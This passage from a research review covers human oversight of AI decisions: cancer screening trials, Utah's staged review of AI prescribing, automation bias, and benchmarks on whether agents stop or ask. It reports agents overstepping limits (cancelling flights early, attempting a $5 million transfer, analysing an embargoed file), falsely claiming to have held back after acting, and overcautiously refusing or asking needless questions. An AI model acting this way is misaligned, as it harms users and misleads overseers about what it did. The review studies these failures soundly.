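The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The trial was planned to count AI-supported screening as no worse if it could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result narrowly met that standard. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, AI-supported screening also found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

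The MASAI trial provides much stronger evidence than a replay of old decisions, because radiologists worked with the system and researchers followed what happened to the women. But it tested a mild form of deferral, in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram and the software decided only whether a second should too. The trial also can't separate the effect of this triage from the effect of the marks on the images, because the AI group had both.

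### Other prospective studies

A model can also refer a case for human review when the people who first read it saw no problem. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a prospective study from 2026, describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score passed a preset level, the case went to a meeting of specialists even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement found more cancers than conventional reading, but it adds to the specialists' work, whereas MASAI's design reduced it.

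Software that clears normal chest X-rays by itself comes closer to deferral as researchers usually define it. In the studies that *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reviewed, such software handled an average of 42.3% of images without a radiologist and detected 97.8% of the abnormal ones. The share it handled ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%, largely because some studies' samples had unusually many sick patients. A hospital can't use another hospital's figures to predict how much radiologist work the software would save unless the two have similar patients.

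Evidence about what happens to patients is still scarce. Of the 21 studies in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, 18 were retrospective and only one was a randomised trial. None measured patient outcomes. England has begun a much larger trial of AI in breast screening, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

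### Fixed review: Utah's prescribing pilots

In CoDoC and MASAI, the model's score determines how much human attention a case receives. A regulator can instead fix the amount of review in advance. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review:

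1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. A physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient.
3. A physician checks a weekly sample.

The stage depends on the number of earlier patients, not on how certain the AI is about the current one. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the pilot to 12 months and specifies that the state's permission is not an endorsement of the technology.

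An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, explains that a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, reviewers check a random sample of about 10%.

Early checks of this kind can rule out a high error rate but not a low one. If a physician found no mistakes in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be about 3%, because a system with that rate has a 5% chance of passing all 100 checks. After 250 renewals without a mistake, the rate could still be about 1.2%. Both calculations assume that later patients resemble the early ones and that the physician notices every mistake.

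Unlike deferral based on confidence, random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate across all cases, including mistakes that the AI makes confidently and would never hand over. But it protects few patients. If reviewers check 10% of renewals at random, they will see only about one mistake in ten. A system could use both methods, deferring low-confidence cases and randomly sampling the rest to check whether its confidence is reliable.

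Critics object to how quickly the review loosens. Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The advocacy group Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such designs becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

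### Does the human still make an independent judgement?

Studies of deferral usually measure workload by counting cases or reads. This assumes that all cases take equal time, but a person who receives only the hard ones may need longer for each. In the 100-case example, the human handles 30% of the cases, which could easily take more than 30% of the time a human would need for all 100.

Another problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. If a system hands over a case and shows its own doubtful answer, the person may simply adopt that answer.

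Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested a related effect in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some could see advice from a language model. The researchers chose questions that the model almost always got wrong, so that relying on it could not be a sensible shortcut. In some conditions, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. The table shows how often participants declined to answer.

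| Experiment | How the advice appeared | Money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Live, on request | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | Prerecorded, on request | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | Prerecorded, on request | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Prerecorded, on request | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | Prerecorded, on request | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Prerecorded, on request | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | Prerecorded, automatic | No | 35% | 1% |
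| 4 | Prerecorded, automatic | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Experiment 1b produced the largest fall, from 44% to 3%, among 310 participants. The model had sometimes failed to respond in the first experiment, so the researchers switched to prerecorded answers. The second experiment also asked participants to rate their confidence on a 100-point scale. With no money at stake, the average rose from 30 to 76 when AI was available. Without payment, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% across the experiments that measured accuracy, so some participants must have given up answers they would have got right by themselves.

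Charging participants for errors helped a little. They asked for advice less often, and those with access to AI gave more right answers. In the third and fourth experiments, those with AI also declined to answer more often, though still far less often than people without it. Larger penalties or professional responsibility like a doctor's might have a stronger effect, but the experiments tested neither.

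The participants were online volunteers answering film trivia, and the advice was nearly always wrong. Good advice can improve people's decisions. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI help and 65% without it.

Deferred cases fall between these two extremes, because a system hands over the cases it is most likely to get wrong. In the 100-case example, the machine's answer is right on only 14 of the 30 deferred cases. If the human copied that answer every time, joint accuracy would drop from 90% to 80%, the same as with no human. If the human copied it on a random half of the deferred cases, they would get about 19 right instead of 24, and joint accuracy would be 85%, no better than the human working alone.

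CoDoC's design avoids this by sending deferred cases to clinicians without the diagnostic model's opinion. This keeps the clinician's judgement independent but withholds any useful clue the model found. In MASAI, radiologists saw the software's marks, and sensitivity rose. Researchers could find out which approach suits a particular system by randomly showing or hiding the machine's answer on deferred cases and comparing how often the human is right.

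## Do AI agents stop and ask when they should?

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a booking system or a file store. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that cancel the flight first and then discover that no suitable seat is available. They report the failure honestly, but the user now has no flight. A careful agent would have looked for a seat before cancelling.

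A chatbot sees the whole question before it answers, but an agent may discover a reason to stop only partway through a task, when it may already have done something irreversible.

Delay also makes questions less useful. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured this on long tasks with incomplete instructions. When agents learned the missing goal at the start, they solved 78% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they learned it after doing 10% of the work, it helped very little. Answers about missing inputs stayed useful until about halfway through the task. After that, asking any kind of question gave worse results than never asking.

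### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

AgentAbstain consists of 263 pairs of tasks. The two versions in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should complete one and stop in the other. Refusing and asking the user a question both count as stopping. The pairing ensures that an agent can't get full marks by refusing everything. In one pair, both versions tell the agent to create a text file and copy it to an archive folder, but one also tells it to permanently delete everything in the parent folder.

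The tasks run in 42 test environments, which simulate services such as travel booking, online shops and file systems. The environments contain 541 tools. Most only look up or verify information, but 176 change something, for example by sending an email.

In 131 of the pairs, the user wants the agent to change something, and the scoring checks both what the agent did and what it said. Software searches the log for the critical actions, such as the deletion, and a language model, GPT-5.4, judges from the agent's final message whether it went ahead or stopped. The agent passes the version it should complete if it takes every critical action and its message shows that it went ahead. It passes the other version if it takes none of the critical actions and explicitly refuses or asks. In the remaining 132 pairs, the user wants only information, so the scoring uses only the message.

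The main measure is paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the agent gets both versions right. Each pair has one version in which the agent should act and one in which it should stop, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the task and acts at random with probability *p* gets both versions right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 25%.

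For each of the eight reasons to stop, the table shows the average paired accuracy of the 17 models that Liu and colleagues tested and the score of the best model.

| Reason to stop | Example | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible beforehand** | | | |
| Missing detail | "Send the patient's record", without saying which patient | 51% | 69% |
| Ambiguous action | "Clean up my Gmail" could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe | 39% | 53% |
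| Contradictory instructions | Find a nonstop flight with at least one stop | 33% | 69% |
| High stakes | Post the user's salary on a company channel | 36% | 53% |
| Missing tool | The agent must verify a request but has no tool for it | 67% | 97% |
| **Found during the task** | | | |
| Broken tool | A search that the task depends on always returns an error | 56% | 76% |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says a meeting is at 2 pm, but the calendar says 3 pm | 28% | 40% |
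| Newly discovered risk | Files in a folder due for clearing are marked "do not delete" | 55% | 74% |

Models did best when they lacked a working tool and worst when two pieces of information disagreed. Whether an agent could see the reason to stop beforehand did not predict how hard a category was. The underlying tasks were easy. For example, models completed 90% of the tasks with sound instructions but stopped in only 41% of the versions with contradictory instructions.

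### Most models are better at acting than at stopping

The best model got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 stayed below 50%.

| Model | Acted when it should | Stopped when it should | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.1% | 66.4% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% |
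| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.0% | 42.8% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 44.2% | 33.0% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The top two models are effectively tied, but Gemini 3.1 Pro more often goes ahead when it should stop, while Claude Opus 4.7 more often interrupts a task it could have finished. Opus was the only model that did better at stopping than at acting.

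Under the cost rule for asking, an agent should be more cautious when a mistake would do more harm. But the models stopped correctly slightly less often in tasks that would have changed something (58.5%) than in tasks that asked only for information (61.8%).

These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so they don't include the strongest agents of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

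### Stopping too late

When agents should have stopped, they did so properly in 59.9% of runs. In 19.7%, they went ahead without objecting. In another 17.8%, they took no critical action but never told the user that anything was wrong. In the remaining 2.6%, they took the action and then claimed to have held back, which Liu and colleagues call post-hoc abstention. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten of the tasks that called for a change.

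Some agents avoided harm only by luck. Three models tried to transfer $5 million from an account that held $4,825.33, and the payment failed only because the simulated bank refused it.

Liu and colleagues also checked when agents went wrong in the three categories where the reason to stop emerges during the task. In 27.6% of 1,637 runs, the reason appeared in a tool's output and the agent carried on. In 8.6%, the agent never found it. In only 1.2% did the agent take a critical action before it could have seen the reason. In one test, seven models cancelled a flight too early, although they could already have seen that the user's instructions for the new booking contradicted each other.

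They conclude that agents mostly fail to act on what they know. This is clear in some cases, such as when GPT-5.4 noted that a file was confidential and under embargo but analysed it for the user anyway. But a fact can appear in a tool's output without the model grasping what it means. In a task about a user's heart rate, the location log placed the user in two places about 7 km apart within ten minutes, and no model treated this as a problem. A better signal of uncertainty might help with failures like this, but it would do little in the first case, where GPT-5.4 had already identified the reason to stop.

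### Does general ability help?

Liu and colleagues argue that knowing when to stop is largely independent of the ability to complete tasks. Within each model, success on one version of a pair was almost unrelated to success on the other, with an average correlation of −0.10. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.5% on one version and 65.4% on the other. If the two skills were unrelated, it would get both versions right 59.2% of the time, which is close to its actual paired accuracy. Newer models were not always better at stopping. DeepSeek V4 Pro acted correctly more often than its predecessor, V3.2, but stopped correctly less often.

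A general readiness to act could hide a connection, because it raises one score and lowers the other. To separate readiness from discrimination, Liu and colleagues borrowed a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of should-stop tasks where the agent stops) − z(share of should-act tasks where it stops)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. An agent that stops in 84% of the tasks where it should and 16% of those where it shouldn't has a d′ of about 2. The models' d′ values ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, these correspond to AUROCs of about 0.76 and 0.93.

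On this measure, the stronger models in some families did better. Scores rose from 1.49 for Gemini 3 Flash to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 1.46 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.73 for Claude Opus 4.7. DeepSeek's score rose only from 1.27 to 1.32, so V4 Pro had mainly become more willing to act. General ability may help an agent recognise when to stop, but training that rewards finished tasks can cancel this benefit.

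### Prompts and checkpoints

The cheapest remedy is an extra instruction. Liu and colleagues reran the benchmark with a mild instruction, which said that the agent may ask or decline if something is unclear, and a strong one, which said that it must check for specific problems and must not proceed if it finds any. (The baselines differ slightly from the main results because the two analyses excluded slightly different failed runs.)

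| Model | Paired accuracy, no instruction | Mild | Strong | Needless stops, none → strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.1% | 55.6% | 62.9% | 5.4% → 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 47.8% | 58.2% | 7.6% → 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1% | 55.5% | 51.2% | 18.8% → 40.7% |

With the strong instruction, Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than any model had without one. Claude Opus 4.7 was already cautious, and the same instruction made it stop in two-fifths of the tasks it should have completed. Developers therefore need to test such an instruction on each model they use. Liu and colleagues also wrote the strong instruction with the eight categories in mind, an advantage few developers would have.

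Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues found a similar effect of wording in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026). They gave coding agents 200 reports of bugs that someone had already fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. Five recent models still made unwanted changes in 35% to 65% of cases. To prevent this, the instructions had to present doing nothing as a way to succeed.

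Developers can also put the check outside the model. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes software that examines each action before the agent can carry it out:

1. It verifies that every required field has a value.
2. It queries the state of the system, retrying up to five times.
3. It has a separate model read the conversation and decide whether the user authorised the action.

Its designers compared this with a prompt alone on 144 simulated office and computing tasks. This kind of check can block an agent that has noticed a problem but is about to continue anyway, which a better confidence score cannot do. The last check still relies on a model's judgement.

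An AgentAbstain score also depends on the software that runs the model, often called a harness. When Liu and colleagues moved Claude Opus 4.7 to a different harness, it stopped correctly more often (92% of cases, up from 79%) but acted correctly less often (70%, down from 76%).

### Needless and missed questions

AgentAbstain accepts either a refusal or a question, so it doesn't show whether an agent can get the information it needs and finish the job. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 300 programming and database-query tasks. In each task, people removed three to five pieces of essential information, obscured them or made them contradictory. One database task, for example, is to count the "quick pit stops" in motor races, with no definition of "quick".

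Agents find most of these gaps only after they start work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the databases, but only 11% when it could just read the tasks.

The agent can ask a simulated colleague for help. The colleague is a language model that supplies missing information if the question targets one of the gaps, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues score the agent with Ask-F1, which combines recall, the share of gaps the agent asked about, with precision, the share of its questions that targeted a gap. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). An agent that asks 50 questions and uncovers four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is under 15%.

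In the table, a model solved a task if at least one of its three attempts was correct.

| Model | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps missed | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 39% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 41% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 77% | 46% |
| **Programming** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 65% | 74% |
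| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 64% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 73% | 48% |

The success rates fell so far partly because an agent has to find every gap. An agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps will find all four in only 14% of attempts. Trinh and colleagues suggest that programming was harder because the models know so many common coding practices that they fill gaps with plausible guesses.

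Training can make agents better at asking questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps it found. Both precision and recall rose on new tasks. A model trained only on database queries also improved at programming, and one trained only on programming improved at database queries, so the models had learned more than the typical gaps in one kind of task.

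#### Newer agents

Scores have since risen sharply. The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* lists Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures appear to be the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Opus 4.6 averaged only 24% in the original results, so those results are not strictly comparable with the leaderboard, but the gains within the leaderboard are large. Agents can rarely solve these tasks by guessing, so the best ones must now identify all the missing information in most tasks, at least once in three attempts. The scores do not measure how many needless questions they ask.

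HiL-Bench also instructs agents to ask the colleague when they get stuck. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) examines how agents that operate a computer serve simulated users with different habits, including some who leave requirements unstated. Users left out requirements most often when they wanted information, yet only two models, GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%), asked a question in more than 5% of such cases. For comparison, the five open models that answered incomplete factual questions in a single turn asked or refused about a third of the time.

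The models asked 609 questions in total. Only 24% were about a requirement that the user had left out, while 53% were about one that the user had already stated and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

Asking a good question did not always lead to a good result. When agents asked about a requirement omitted from an information task, they went on to meet it in 10 of 33 cases, compared with 61% of the time when the original request stated the same requirements. About 9% of the simulated users' replies conflicted with the task, and agents that received one scored about half as well as the others. *SWE-Clar* (2026), in which coding agents question a simulated client before they build a program, distinguishes these problems by giving separate scores for what the agent learned and what it built.

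### When is a question warranted?

These benchmarks define a needless question differently. If a user tells an agent to delete a folder, AgentAbstain may require the agent to ask for confirmation first. HiL-Bench would count the same question as irrelevant because no information is missing. In *PersonaCUABench*, the right choice depends on the user. On tasks that required action, agents asked a question in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the work first and in 16% when the user had told them to go ahead. Most of the questions in the first group were requests for confirmation.

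Some of AgentAbstain's cases are debatable. The location log in the heart-rate task shows the user moving 7 km in ten minutes, or 42 km/h, which is an ordinary speed for a car. Liu and colleagues consider the log impossible for someone on foot and criticise models that explained it as the user being "likely in transit".

Language models generated all of AgentAbstain's tasks and environments. Three of its authors reviewed a sample of 100 pairs, and each rated between 94% and 98% of them as well designed. Three outside reviewers gave similar ratings to 40 other pairs. But nobody has measured how often people would stop in the same tasks, so it is unclear what score a sensible human assistant would get. The simulated services also change only when the agent acts, whereas in a real service, a seat can sell out while the agent is still checking.

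The judge is a smaller concern. GPT-5.4, which served as the judge, disagreed with the majority of human raters on only 4 of 200 responses, even though its instructions included whether the agent was supposed to act or stop. Replacing it with either of two other judges changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's paired accuracy to 55% or 64%. The treatment of silent stops matters more, since counting them as correct would raise the best score to about 75%. In the main results, each model ran each task only once, which leaves a margin of error of about 5.5 points.

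### None of the agents used a knowledge hierarchy

AgentAbstain ran its models in general-purpose agent software, and HiL-Bench used a standard framework for coding agents. Neither gave the agents a taxonomy or a back-off procedure, so the results are not evidence for or against organising knowledge this way. Huang and colleagues built a system for agents that does replace unsupported claims with broader ones, but it edits only the agent's text and does not change its actions.

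Back-off is harder to apply to actions. An agent can say that a meeting is "some time in March", but it needs an exact date to book a flight. An empty field in a booking could still show the agent what to ask about, as an empty entry in a knowledge base does. The first check in *Designing for Doubt* uses a plain list of required fields in this way. It would catch a missing date but not a date that conflicts with the user's calendar, and conflicting evidence was the hardest category in AgentAbstain.

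An agent could instead choose an action that is easier to undo. In one AgentAbstain task, the user asked the agent to "finalize" an email draft, which could mean saving it or sending it. Claude Opus 4.7 saved it. Liu and colleagues call this safety by luck, because the model never mentioned the ambiguity. If an agent ranked its possible actions by how easily the user could reverse them, it could save the draft on purpose, then ask whether to send it.
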